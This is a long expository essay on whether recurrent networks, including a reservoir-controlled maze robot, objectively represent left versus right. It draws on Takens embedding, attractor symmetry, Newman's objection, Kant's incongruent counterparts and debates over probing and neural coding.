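Suppose a second observer records a different generic measurement and obtains the map H′. The map H′H⁻¹ is a diffeomorphism that converts the first observer's lists into the second's. When the system takes a step, the lists change from H(x) to H(φ(x)) and from H′(x) to H′(φ(x)), so H′H⁻¹ also converts the first observer's update rule into the second's, which makes it a conjugacy. The two observers will therefore agree on the Betti numbers, the intrinsic dimension, the fixed points with their eigenvalues, the Lyapunov exponents and the topological entropy,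 even if each recorded only one neuron.

Two observers of the same network need not agree on distances. Suppose the state moves round a circle in 700 equal steps and both observers record the cosine of its angle. The first plots each reading against the one that follows it and gets an ellipse about 223 times as long as it is wide. The second plots each reading against the one 175 steps later and gets a perfect circle. Both find one loop, but states on opposite long sides of the ellipse can be close together in the first plot and far apart in the second.

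### When "generic" fails

A property of measurements is generic if it holds on a set that contains a countable intersection of open, dense sets. An arbitrarily small adjustment can then give the property to any measurement that lacks it. The measurement an observer uses may still lack the property.

An observer who records only |x| from the two-choice system, dx/dt = x − x³, finds one attractor instead of two. If x(t) is a possible history of the system, so is −x(t), and both give the same record. The observer therefore cannot tell them apart using any number of delayed values, however long the recording. The recorded value r = |x| follows dr/dt = r − r³ with r ≥ 0, and its only attractor is at r = 1. Recording x², which is smooth, has the same flaw.

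Averaging readings of x² cannot distinguish the two attractors, because x² equals 1 at both, but a slightly asymmetric measurement can. The measurement x² + 0.01x gives 1.01 at one attractor and 0.99 at the other. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single reading hardly separates them, but the average of 100 readings has a standard error of only 0.005.

Real measurements are not random functions of the whole state, so missing connections and symmetry can both hide part of it from an observer. If a recorded neuron receives no signals, even indirectly, from some part of the network, its activity never reveals what that part is doing. In the maze, an observer might record only the sum of the eight distances to the walls. If the sensors sit symmetrically and the right-hand lap exactly mirrors the left-hand one, this sum repeats every 350 steps, and the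 observer finds one short cycle instead of the full circuit. The random reservoir has no such mirror symmetry, so the real laps probably differ a little. Whether an observer could detect the difference depends on the noise.

### Networks that embed their input

A network that receives a signal is itself an observer with a partial view. O’Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Embedding of Low‑Dimensional Sensory Dynamics in Recurrent Networks*, ask when its state becomes a faithful copy of the state of whatever produces the signal. Their theorem assumes smooth maps and these conditions:

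- The source moves round a circle or a torus without ever exactly repeating, and a smooth change of coordinates turns its motion into steady rotation.
- The network does not influence the source.
- At every step, and for every input in the relevant range, the network shrinks small differences between its own states by at least a factor ρ < 1.
- ρκ < 1, where κ bounds how much the source's motion stretches small distances when run backwards. For steady rotation, κ = 1.
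- The network has more than 2d units, where d is the dimension of the source.

For a generic measurement of the source and a generic network of this kind, the network's state settles into a smooth, one-to-one function of the source's state. The shrinking removes the effect of the network's starting state, so the state comes to depend only on the history of the input. The contribution of readings more than L steps old falls like ρᴸ, so the state approximately encodes a finite list of past readings, much like Takens's list. Three units are enough if the source's states form a circle, and five are enough if they form a two-dimensional torus.

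O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella also trained small tanh networks to predict such signals. They counted "collisions", pairs of states that were far apart in the source but less than 0.1 apart in the network. Collisions became rarer as they added units, most sharply near three units for the circle and five for the torus. This supports the threshold only modestly, because distances between activity patterns tend to grow with the number of units, which by itself makes collisions rarer under a fixed cutoff.

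Training usually broke the shrinking condition. The recurrent weights could then stretch a difference between states, by a factor of up to 1.48, yet networks started in different states still converged. O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella suggest that the networks still shrink differences for the inputs they actually receive. The choice of coordinates may also contribute. For example, the rule x₁ → 0.9x₁ + x₂, x₂ → 0.5x₂ can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.4 in one step, but after a shear of the coordinates it shrinks every difference by at least 10%.

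The theorem does not cover the maze robot, whose steering changes its sensor readings. It also does not cover networks with several stable states under the same input, such as those trained on the flip-flop task, because it assumes that the network always forgets its starting state, and a network that does so can't hold a memory indefinitely.

### Recovering a state by predicting measurements

If a network predicts a list of future readings to within ε, any two source states that it merges must have future readings that differ by at most 2ε. Zhang and colleagues build a more general theory on this kind of argument. They fix a set of possible measurements, called queries, and define a state as the complete list of responses to them, so two conditions of a system that give the same responses count as one state. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their responses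 to any query, so it doesn't depend on how the states are labeled.

An encoder turns some of the responses into a learned state, from which a predictor estimates the responses to other, "target" queries. Let L be the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve from this learned state, and R the smallest worst-case error in recovering the complete list. Then

L ≤ R ≤ ω(2L)

where ω(r) is the greatest distance between two states whose target responses differ by at most r. The upper bound holds because the predictor must treat merged states alike. Its answer is within L of the correct one for both, so their target responses differ by at most 2L.

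For the two-choice system, with x between −1 and 1, suppose the queries include both x and |x|, but the only target is |x|. An encoder that keeps only |x| allows perfect prediction, so L = 0. The states −1 and 1 have the same target response but are 2 apart, so ω(0) = 2, and the best recovery error is 1. If |x| were the only query, −1 and 1 would count as the same state, and |x| would identify the state exactly.

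A fixed, continuous encoder gives a homeomorphic copy of the set of states if that set is compact, the targets together distinguish every pair of states, and the prediction error goes to zero as targets are added. The number of targets needed can be large. In the low-dimensional version of the bound, an extra error term falls like m^(−1/(2d)) for m well-chosen targets. Halving that term takes four times as many targets when d = 1 and 1,024 times as many when d = 5.

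The evidence from brains is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used recordings from the hippocampal region of rats, where nobody knows the true state, so they substituted the hidden activity of a network trained on the same data. Training a smaller network to predict neural activity raised the R² for recovering this substitute by 0.024 over the same network before training. This shows that two models of the recordings share some information, which is a much weaker result than recovering the animal's state.

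### Models fitted to a few neurons

Researchers often fit a model network to recorded neurons and then look for attractors in the model. Qian and colleagues tested this on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time: a line attractor and a feedforward chain, which holds a memory by passing it from one pattern of activity to the next and has no slow direction of its own. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

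Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a single slow direction, with a time constant more than 64 times the next longest. By a common criterion, a ratio above 2 indicates an approximate line attractor, so the procedure found a line attractor in the chain, which has none. Every smooth change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues, but recording only 5% of the neurons is not a change of coordinates and need not preserve them.

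A simpler chain driven by noise shows how the error arises. Each neuron receives its input from the one before it, and the observer records only the last few. The first recorded neuron gets a slowly changing input from the unrecorded part of the chain. The fitted model includes only the recorded neurons, so it reproduces this slowness by making that neuron excite itself. Qian and colleagues prove that as the unrecorded part of the chain grows, the model's largest eigenvalue approaches 1, the value for a perfect line attractor, although every eigenvalue of the real connections is 0.

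The fitted model did recover the line attractor, even from a small sample, when the connections were symmetric and the circuit really was close to a line attractor. But in nonlinear networks with other kinds of connections, four fitting methods all produced the wrong attractors when given 5% or 10% of the neurons, often including a cycle that the original network lacked. Delay lists did not seem to distinguish the two integrating circuits either. This failure doesn't contradict Takens's theorem, which covers neither outside inputs nor a record of a single trial, but it does limit the theorem's practical value.

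*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many neurons such inferences need. In a simplified model with two stable states, the error in the growth rate near the middle point is proportional to the circuit's timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons, as long as those neurons are a small fraction of the network. A circuit with a timescale ten times longer would therefore need 100 times as many recorded neurons for the same error.

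Recovering the states accurately does not guarantee the right dynamics. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated the standard model of a nerve cell, in which three hidden gates control the flow of ions. They trained models on current and voltage alone, then fitted a map from each model's state and the voltage to the gates. When the experimenter held the voltage at set values, this map recovered the fastest gate with an R² above 0.99, but the rates of change that the model implied for that gate agreed poorly with the true equations. Voltage alone gave an R² of 0.976, so the model's state added little to the score. Small errors in a fast variable can also produce large errors in its rate of change. If a gate has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value can contribute an error of 0.1 per millisecond to its rate of change.

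### Noise, short records and unrecorded inputs

Takens's theorem assumes exact readings. For the observer who plots successive values of cos θ, the ellipse is only about 0.013 wide. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide the loop, even though different states give different pairs of exact readings. Waiting 175 steps between readings solves the problem in this example, but an observer who doesn't know the system has to find a good delay from the data.

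A recording also has to include the states it is meant to describe. Without noise, a two-choice system that starts at x = 0.5 moves towards 1, so even an observer who records x exactly never sees the attractor at −1. Zhang and colleagues account for this with a coverage term, the largest distance from any possible set of responses to the nearest recorded one. More target queries don't reduce this distance, and if it is large, a model can fit every recorded point and still have a useless guarantee.

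Inputs cause a different problem, because Takens's theorem is about a system that runs by itself. If a unit follows x → x/2 + u/2 and starts at 0, the next reading is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the cue u is 1 or −1. An observer who doesn't record the cue can see the same state lead to either reading. If the input follows its own low-dimensional rule, we can treat its source as part of the system and add its dimension to d. Otherwise the observer has to record the input too. Zang and colleagues also found that a map fitted under some inputs may fail under others. With three hidden variables, their models recovered the gates with an average R² of 0.995 under the kinds of stimulation used in training, but only 0.38 under new kinds. With six hidden variables, the average R² under new kinds rose to 0.84.

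The uncued maze robot and its network run without outside input, so they fit the theorem's assumptions fairly well, apart from noise. But someone who records the cued network without also recording its cue lines can't tell whether the network or the experimenters caused a change of side.

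## Why no invariant says which state is left

An observer who recorded every neuron and every input, without noise and for as long as necessary, would avoid the problems of a partial view. Even this observer could not always work out from the dynamics which of two attractors is "left". The two-choice system, dx/dt = x − x³, shows why. If we set y = −x, then

dy/dt = −(x − x³) = y − y³

The map h(x) = −x turns the equation into itself and swaps the attractors at −1 and 1. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) defines an automorphism as a structure-preserving map from a structure to itself, and this swap is an automorphism of the dynamics. The argument has three premises:

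1. An invariant of the dynamics has the same value at a state x as at the relabelled state h(x), provided that we relabel the dynamics by h too.
2. Relabelling by h(x) = −x leaves the dynamics of the two-choice system exactly as they were.
3. This relabelling takes the attractor at −1 to the attractor at 1.

Every invariant of the dynamics therefore has the same value at both attractors. If invariants alone made a state "left", both attractors would be left or neither would. The first premise is the definition of an invariant and the other two are short calculations, so identifying the left attractor requires something besides the dynamics. The signs of −1 and 1 don't identify it, because an observer who uses y gives each attractor the opposite sign.

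The swap exchanges the two basins but preserves the division of states into basins. The dynamics therefore determine that there are two basins and whether any two states belong to the same one.

This kind of symmetry causes practical problems in some echo state networks. Herteux and Räth (2020), in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*, studied a common design whose units use tanh and receive no constant input. Because tanh(−v) = −tanh(v), reversing the sign of every input also reverses every state and output. Training on the reversed data gives the same readout weights, because the sign changes in the states and the targets cancel.

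They trained such networks to predict the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and then let each network run on its own predictions. In 82% of 1,000 runs, the prediction jumped to an inverted copy of the training data, which they call the mirror-attractor. The original and inverted data produce the same weights, so we would have to look at the training data to tell which attractor is the original.

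The maze robot's network lacks this symmetry because its units also receive a constant input. Herteux and Räth found that shifting the input breaks the symmetry completely, but adding a constant to the output does not.

### When the attractors differ

In a less symmetric system, invariants can tell the attractors apart. For example,

dx/dt = −x(x + 1)(x − 2)

has attractors at −1 and 2, with eigenvalues −3 and −6. Smooth changes of coordinates preserve these eigenvalues, so any two observers can agree on which attractor is "the slow one" and which is "the fast one".

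No invariant determines which attractor corresponds to left. Suppose two engineers build the same system into two robots. The first connects the motor so that the robot turns left when x is positive, and the second so that it turns right. The dynamics are identical, but the fast attractor turns one robot left and the other right. Any rule that named the attractors from the dynamics alone would give the same answer for both robots, so it would be wrong about one of them.

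### Newman's objection to pure structure

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a more basic doubt about how much a description of pure structure can tell us. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains that two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one correspond to related members of the other. A group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each two who know each other.

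Newman objects that if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains. Any collection with the right number of things has such a relation, because we can define one by listing which things it joins.

The same objection applies to careless claims about networks. The system dx/dt = −x has one attractor, at 0. Its states are the real numbers, like those of the two-choice system, so we can relate state a to state b whenever the two-choice system would move from a to b in one unit of time. Under this relation, the states of the one-attractor system have two attractors. So the claim that *some* relation among a network's states has two attractors is true of almost any network.

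Newman makes an exception for the structure that "a given, definite, relation" produces. The network's actual update rule is such a relation, because an experimenter can put the network into a state and observe which state follows. Describing the rule's fixed points or cycles therefore gives more information than the number of states.

Newman considers two replies on Russell's behalf. The first is to count only "real" relations, not "fictitious" ones defined only by listing the things they join. But once we know one structure, we can use it to name the objects, and the names supply further real relations. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins a to each of the other three. The second is to count only important relations. Newman answers that if we know only what the relations join, we have no basis for calling one more important than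 another.

Newman's own solution is to accept that we directly know one relation, which he calls causal proximity, and can then learn the structure it gives to unperceived events. He acknowledges that if we know one thing that isn't structural, someone may ask why we can't know others.

The problem also arises in the study of consciousness, where some theories define an experience, such as seeing red, by its relations to all other experiences. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) suggests answering Newman's objection by giving each experience an internal structure. This would not determine which attractor of the two-choice system represents left, because the swap maps all the structure around one attractor onto the structure around the other.

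### Kant's two hands

Knowing how the parts of a thing relate to one another may still leave left and right undecided. Kant (1768) argued this in *Concerning the Ultimate Ground of the Differentiation of Directions in Space*, using a pair of hands as his example. A list of the sizes, proportions and relative positions of all the parts of a right hand also describes its mirror-image left hand. Yet however we turn one hand, it can't fill exactly the same space as the other. Kant calls such pairs incongruent counterparts.

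We can distinguish a left hand from a right hand using three arrows from the wrist, one to the tip of the thumb, one to the tip of the middle finger and one straight out from the palm. The determinant of their coordinates is positive for one hand and negative for the other. Rotating a hand doesn't change the sign, but reflecting it does. Reflecting both hands together changes both signs, so whether two hands match is invariant under rotations and reflections of the whole space. Which sign the right hand has depends on how we arranged the axes.

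Kant then imagines that the first thing created was a single hand, and he insists that it would have to be either left or right. If space were only a set of relations between pieces of matter, nothing could make the hand one or the other, because the relations among its parts are the same in both cases. The hand would then fit either side of a human body, which is impossible. He concludes that the difference lies in the hand's relation to absolute space, which exists independently of matter.

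According to Severo (2011), in *Three Remarks on the Interpretation of Kant on Incongruent Counterparts*, Peter Remnant may have been the first of many critics to attack this last step, and some critics have shown that relational theories of space can explain such pairs equally well. For example, a relationist can say that two hands either match or don't, but that a hand with nothing to compare it with is neither left nor right.

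*The Asymmetry of Space* (2016) tries to answer a second common criticism, that Kant has no way to connect handedness to absolute space. If space has no preferred direction, a right hand has the same relations to it as a left hand, so adding space to the description doesn't distinguish the two hands.

Kant gave up his main conclusion soon afterwards. In *Incongruent Counterparts and The Intuitive Nature of Space*, Winterbourne interprets Kant's later view as meaning that left and right presuppose a perceiving mind, so it makes no sense to ask whether a lone hand is left or right.

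Winterbourne also describes a partial defence by Graham Nerlich, who holds that the space around an object determines whether it can be left- or right-handed at all. A flat glove shape can become its own mirror image by sliding once around a Möbius band (a strip with a half twist), but it can't do so by sliding on an ordinary flat sheet. Similarly, whether we can swap the attractors at −1 and 1 depends on the dynamics around them, not just on the two points.

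Another of Kant's examples is closer to what a robot needs. Even with a perfect map of the stars, we would not know on which side of north to look for the sunrise unless we also knew how to hold the map in relation to our own hands.

### Adding the sensors and motors

For a robot, the sensors and motors can play the role of the hands. Suppose the two-choice system steers by the output o = r(x) = x, and the robot turns left when o is positive. As in the comparison of two maze networks, we now require a relabelling h to preserve the output as well as the dynamics:

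r(h(x)) = r(x)

The swap fails this test because r(−x) = −x. "Left" then means the set of states that lead to a left turn, which is the basin where x > 0. An observer who uses the coordinate y = −x writes the readout as o = −y and describes the same states by y < 0.

If the output were x² instead, the swap would pass the test. It should, because both attractors would give an output of 1 and the robot would do the same thing in either.

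Inputs can exclude the swap too. In the one-unit network with F(x, u) = x/2 + u/2, where u is 1 for the "left" cue and −1 for "right",

−F(x, u) = F(−x, −u)

Reversing the state therefore preserves the update rule only if we also swap the cues. If the cues keep their meaning, we can call the state near 1 "left" because the "left" cue produces it.

Naming a state by its past inputs can give a different label from naming it by its future outputs. In the uncued maze robot, the states that follow a right turn also lead to a left turn, so they are "right" states by past inputs and "left" states by future outputs. Both names are correct, but researchers have to specify which one they mean.

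The output also helps us decide where "left" ends and "right" begins on the maze network's loop, which topology does not determine. If we label each combined state of the robot and its network by the robot's next turn, the label changes when the robot completes a turn. We still have to decide what counts as completing a turn, such as crossing a line on the floor just past the fork.

### A mirrored robot in a mirrored maze

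Now suppose we build a mirror image of the maze and the robot, including the robot's sensors and steering, so a positive output turns the new robot right instead of left. Its network has the same weights as the original's.

If we start the two robots at mirrored positions with their networks in the same state, their sensor readings, network states and outputs stay equal. The map h(x) = x preserves the dynamics, the inputs and the outputs, but whenever the first robot turns left, the second turns right. All distances and timings within the first robot and its maze match those within the second, just as the distances within Kant's two hands match. Adding the sensors and motors therefore identifies the states that lead to a positive output, but we need something outside the robot and its maze to call the resulting turn "left".

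A single robot can have the same ambiguity. The figure-8 maze is its own mirror image. Suppose the robot's body is also symmetric and its network is of the kind Herteux and Räth studied, with the differences between left and right sensor readings as its only inputs. Then reflecting the robot's position and reversing the sign of every activity turns one possible run into another. If the robot has only one cycle, the second run is the same cycle half a circuit later, and nothing in the robot or the maze determines which half is the left one.

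We can settle the matter by putting both robots in one room, facing the same way. One turns towards the door and the other towards the window. They turn in opposite directions whatever we call those directions, and we can call the door side "left" because it is on the side of our own left hand. If we mirrored the room and ourselves as well, the ambiguity would return. Our mirrored counterparts would say "left" where we would say "right", and neither group would be wrong.

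Even so, two distant laboratories might be able to use a radioactive decay experiment to agree on which side to call left. Winterbourne mentions the suggestion that a lone hand could be left or right if some laws of physics distinguish between the two. Experiments in the 1950s showed that the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, does. The decay experiment would still be a frame outside the robot, whose steering doesn't depend on radioactive decay.

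The distinction between two states can therefore be intrinsic to a system even though their names are relational. In the two-choice system, the dynamics alone separate the basins, and "left" describes how one of them is connected to a body and its surroundings. Once we have fixed a frame, the wiring and the maze, not the observer, determine which states lead to a left turn, and an observer who misclassifies a state will predict the wrong turn. Kant also mentions a screw and a nut whose threads wind in opposite directions. They wouldn't fit together even if we exchanged the names of the two kinds of thread.

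## What an objective claim about left and right requires

"The network represents left versus right" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not support another. The table lists six versions of the claim, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what Chaix-Eichel and colleagues' maze study contributes to each.

| Claim | Property it needs | Evidence from the maze study | Experiment that would test it |
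|---|---|---|---|
| The two situations lead to different states | two sets of states that do not touch | yes, from probes in the corridor | hold out whole passes when testing the probes |
| The difference lasts until the choice | sets that stay apart at every step up to the fork | yes, for one length of corridor | lengthen the corridor |
| The states are tied to left and right turns | a fixed match between sets and turns, given the readout and the body | only under strict alternation | block a branch so that the robot repeats a side |
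| Changing the state changes the turn | steering that depends on which set the state is in | indirect | swap the states of two passes |
| The same distinction holds in mazes of different shape but equal topology | one division of states that fits every maze | none | carry a probe or a state from one maze to another |
| Something can read or set the distinction flexibly | a named reader or input | setting only, in the cued network | add a second readout, or switch the cue off early |

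### Six experiments on one robot

A longer corridor would show how the maze robot remembers its side, which it does for the length of one corridor. If the leak alone preserves the trace, the difference between the two passes halves every 38 steps, so an extra 380 steps would reduce it to about a thousandth. Alternation should then become unreliable as the corridor grows. If the recurrent connections sustain the difference, it could last much longer.

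The third claim is harder to test because many descriptions pick out the same states. When turns alternate strictly, for example, the robot has just gone right exactly when it is on an odd-numbered pass. Suppose the robot has just gone right, and a temporary wall closes the left branch and forces it to go right again. On the next pass, the robot will turn left if its network registers the last side visited, but right if the network steps through a fixed sequence. The robot might also get lost, since the network's training included no such walls.

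To test whether the state controls the turn, researchers could record the network's state at one point in the corridor before a left turn and before a right turn. They would then run the robot again and, at the same point before a left turn, replace the network's state with the one recorded before the right turn. If the robot turns right, the state controls the turn. The swap uses no distances or directions, so researchers with different coordinates would run the same experiment.

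If this robot's position and heading are the same on both passes, the result is almost certain in advance, because without noise, position, heading and the network's state determine the next turn. A failure would mean that small differences in the robot's path help carry the memory.

Finding out which part of the state matters, however, requires changing only part of it, and what counts as a part depends on the coordinates. Straight-line changes can also mislead, as in the weekday steering experiments. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the AI company Goodfire, reports that in a video model of a car in a valley, such changes garbled the frames or made the car jump to another position. A researcher who tried only straight-line changes might have concluded that the state does not control the car's position.

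Even if some division of the network's states separates left from right in each maze, a single division may not work across mazes of different shapes. Suppose one measurement of the state is 1 before left turns and −1 before right turns in the first maze, but 4 and 2 in a longer maze. A probe with its boundary at 0 is perfect in the first maze but labels every state in the second "left". Separating left from right in the second maze requires a different probe, such as one with its boundary at 3. A homeomorphism between the two loops of activity can't show whether a single division works in both mazes, because any two loops are homeomorphic.

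The network's own readout is a fixed decoder. If the robot alternates between left and right in the longer maze without retraining, the same weights turn its states into correct steering in both mazes. The doctoral project at Inria uses mazes with different geometry but the same topology, so it could test this directly.

The cues let an experimenter set the turn in the cued network, but they don't show that the network stores the instruction, because the cue stays on throughout the corridor. Switching the cue off 50 steps before the fork would help test this. At the cued network's leak rate, about 4% of the cue's effect would remain at the fork if nothing else preserved it.

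Chaix-Eichel and colleagues present their probes as a proof of concept for "observer networks", which would imitate the prefrontal cortex by linking sensory information to actions. But nothing in the experiment used the probes' predictions. A second readout that made the robot slow down before left turns would show that the same state can serve another purpose.

### Objectivity as invariance

The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms". Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) connects this sentence with the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who writes in *Invariances* that invariance under a wide range of significant transformations "is exactly what constitutes objectiveness".

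A review in The New York Review of Books illustrates the idea with temperature scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures but preserve certain relationships between them. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second interval is twice as long as the first on both scales. But 40 is twice 20, while 104 is about one and a half times 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. By the same standard, the claim that the maze network's two groups of corridor states don't touch is objective, but the claim that a given state's nearest neighbour belongs to the left group is not.

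This test is good at removing artefacts of description but less good at picking out what matters. Suppes, in *Invariance, symmetry and meaning*, credits Lindenbaum and Tarski with the classical result that the relations invariant under every one-to-one mapping of the world onto itself are exactly the logical ones. So the properties that survive the most transformations need not be the interesting ones, as arbitrary relabellings of the maze network's states showed.

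Nozick partly avoids this objection with the word "significant", because we don't have to consider every mapping. But we then need a reason to call some transformations significant and others not, which is the choice of group that Klein left open.

### A variable that the network never uses

A researcher can also learn from an invariant that is useless to the robot. Suppose we connect a light sensor to the maze robot's reservoir and train the readout while a lamp in the room switches on and off at random. The lamp affects the reservoir's activity, so a probe can probably decode whether it is on. But the lamp has nothing to do with the correct route, so training favours readout weights that cancel its effect on the steering.

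Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let m be 1 before a left turn and −1 before a right turn, let c be 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and let the activities be

x₁ = 0.8m + 0.6c

x₂ = 0.6m − 0.8c

The robot steers by o = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, which equals m. A probe with weights 0.6 and −0.8 gives c. Suppose also that the lamp does not affect how m changes from one pass to the next.

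Most of the properties we have considered are the same for both variables. If all four combinations are equally common, the state has 1 bit of mutual information with each variable. A flat boundary separates the states by either variable, and changing either moves the state by a distance of 2. No invertible relabelling can merge the lamp-on states with the lamp-off states. Yet removing all trace of the lamp from the robot's network would not change its route. If "represents" is meant to help explain what the robot does, invariance is not enough for representation.

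Some researchers would accept that the network represents the lamp. Information-theoretic probing is the clearest version of their approach. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing should estimate the mutual information between a network's states and a property. That claim concerns only measurement. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the stronger assumption often behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Researchers have used probe accuracy to argue, for instance, that the language model BERT processes surface features first, then syntax, then meaning.

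Anyone can test decodability from recordings alone, and a failure to decode a variable at least shows what a particular decoder can't do. But decodability is too weak to be a sufficient condition for representation. If we ignore noise, the maze network's state is a function of its starting state and the sensor readings so far. By the data processing inequality, a file containing both has at least as much information about the next turn as the state does. If decodability were sufficient, a hard disk storing that file would represent the next turn at least as well as the network that steers the robot.

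Restricting the decoder to weighted sums excludes many such cases, but not the lamp, which a weighted sum decodes perfectly. Comparing the results with a simple baseline is another partial remedy. *Pareto Probing* (2020) includes random vectors among the representations it tests, and argues that "toyish" probing tasks reveal little about how much more linguistic information BERT captures than standard baselines. In neuroscience, a random reservoir can serve as such a baseline, as the Bordeaux group showed with splitter cells.

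### Codes that only the experimenter can read

The researcher who decodes the lamp has a record of when it was on, while the network has only x₁ and x₂. The neuroscientist Romain Brette's main objection to the idea of neural codes is similar. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he argues that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known, and that it depends on details of the experiment that the measured activity doesn't contain.

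The maze probes have both features. They learned from labels the researchers supplied, and their predictions of the next turn are correct only as long as the robot alternates. If a wall forced the robot to turn right twice in a row, a prediction of "left next" would be wrong even though the network was in its usual state.

In *Neural coding*, his reply to commentators, Brette (2019) discusses heart cells, whose firing rate varies with running speed. Two commentators deny that these cells encode speed, but define a neural code as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. Brette replies that this definition doesn't explain why the heart is an exception.

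Other commentators suggested asking what the brain might decode instead of what the experimenter can. Brette objects to this too. He argues that the brain does not turn its activity back into a list of stimulus values, and that if a code needs a reader who understands it, we must then explain the reader's understanding, and so on without end.

The regress is a problem only if the reader has to understand what it reads. The maze robot's readout only computes a weighted sum, and nothing in the robot has to interpret a state as meaning "left". The readout and the recurrent connections are readers in a purely causal sense, since the direction the robot goes depends on the state.

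Brette makes a related point that applies to much of the work on neural manifolds. Some commentators proposed that populations of neurons encode relations between stimuli through relations between their responses. He answers that the responses only instantiate such a relation, and that it is the observer who notices it. For example, the activity of head-direction cells has the same circular order as the directions. But this order matters to the animal only if some process depends on it, such as one that moves the activity around the ring as the head turns. A barcode with one long bar for a loop doesn't show whether such a process exists.

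In *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) defend coding as a way of analysing the brain. Brette holds that only the whole organism has a function, and that the brain's circular causes don't fit a chain from input to encoder to decoder to output. Barack and Jaegle reply that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, as when they say the heart's function is to circulate blood, even when the goal belongs to the whole organism. They add that a system with circular causes can contain encoding and decoding relations between each pair of its parts.

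Barack and Jaegle's reply is convincing on the question it addresses. The maze robot's steering changes its sensor readings, which change its steering, yet we can still identify the readout and study what it does. But they explicitly leave aside Brette's arguments about representation, so their reply doesn't show that the network represents the lamp.

### Counting only what the system uses

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's account separates the turn from the lamp. On this view, something inside a system represents when it has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processes that serve a task or function. Such functions typically come from learning and natural selection. The lamp's correlation with the network's state plays no part in the robot's task, so it doesn't count as representation. The trained readout does use the difference between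 the two passes, so that difference counts even though the reservoir is random.

This account may also help to decide whether we should name the maze network's states by the last turn or the next one. The task is to take the side the robot did not take last time. A correlation with the last turn explains why going left is correct now, whereas the correlation with the next turn is a result of the steering. On a use-based account, we therefore have a reason to call the state a record of where the robot has been. (This is an application of the account to the robot, and someone who thinks of the state as an instruction to the motors could resist it.)

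Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into tests for language models. She proposes three criteria for saying that a component's activity represents a property:

- The activity carries information about the property, in the sense that a probe can predict it well enough on new inputs.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
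- The activity can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

Testing whether a system uses information requires an intervention. Harding asks whether the system's performance gets worse when we reduce the information in an activity "relative to how the downstream system" decodes it, and leave the activity otherwise unchanged. We usually can't observe how the downstream system decodes the activity, so she substitutes a set of successful probes that could plausibly resemble that system. For example, if everything downstream is linear, the probes should be linear too. The intervention must make every probe's predictions less certain, as measured by their entropy. She leaves open which probes belong in the set.

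Under this definition, any increase in entropy counts, however small. If a probe gives a left turn a probability of 0.99 and the intervention lowers it to 0.98, the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.14 bits. This meets the condition, although the change would make almost no difference to the robot. Swapping the states of two passes might change the probability from 0.99 to 0.01, which would reverse the turn but leave the entropy at 0.08, so the swap doesn't meet the condition. The fourth claim needs an intervention that reverses the distinction between left and right rather than erasing it.

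"Otherwise unchanged" is also hard to satisfy. Suppose a researcher silences the first neuron in the lamp example. The output becomes 0.6x₂ = 0.36m − 0.48c, whose sign depends only on c, so the robot now turns right whenever the lamp is on and left whenever it is off. Silencing the neuron removed the cancellation that had kept the lamp from affecting the steering, but the researcher might conclude that the network had been using the lamp all along. Subtracting m(0.8, 0.6) from the state instead removes only the turn, and the output becomes zero.

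Harding's third criterion is useful because applying it requires us to decide what a state is about. Suppose noise pushes the maze network from one strand to the other, so that the robot turns right twice in a row. If we define a state by the turn that follows it, the state after the noise was correct, because a right turn followed. If we define it by the last turn, the state was wrong, because it normally follows a left turn and the robot had just turned right. This error explains why the robot failed to alternate.

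*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of this proposal. It argues that making the criteria depend on a particular task makes claims about representation less general, so they explain less. It also argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The paper accepts that task-dependence does little harm when the aim is to test particular applications, as Harding's is.

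A task-relative account is less general, as the maze robot shows. If someone fits new readout weights so that the robot keeps to the right-hand wall, the reservoir's connections stay the same, but the old distinction between left and right may no longer affect the steering. On this account, whether the reservoir represents left and right would depend on which readout we had attached. That loss of generality seems acceptable here, because the most we could claim about the reservoir alone is that it makes the distinction available.

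### A distinction that no flat boundary finds

The opposite case is a network that relies on a distinction its investigators can't decode. Suppose each of two neurons has an activity of 1 or −1, and the robot turns left if the two agree and right if they differ. All four combinations are equally common. Two further units and an output are enough to produce this behaviour:

p = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

q = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

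o = p + q − 1

The output is 1 when the activities agree and −1 when they differ. Neither neuron alone has any mutual information with the turn, and a flat boundary can classify at most three of the four states correctly. A researcher who used only linear decoding would find no reliable representation of the turn in x₁ and x₂.

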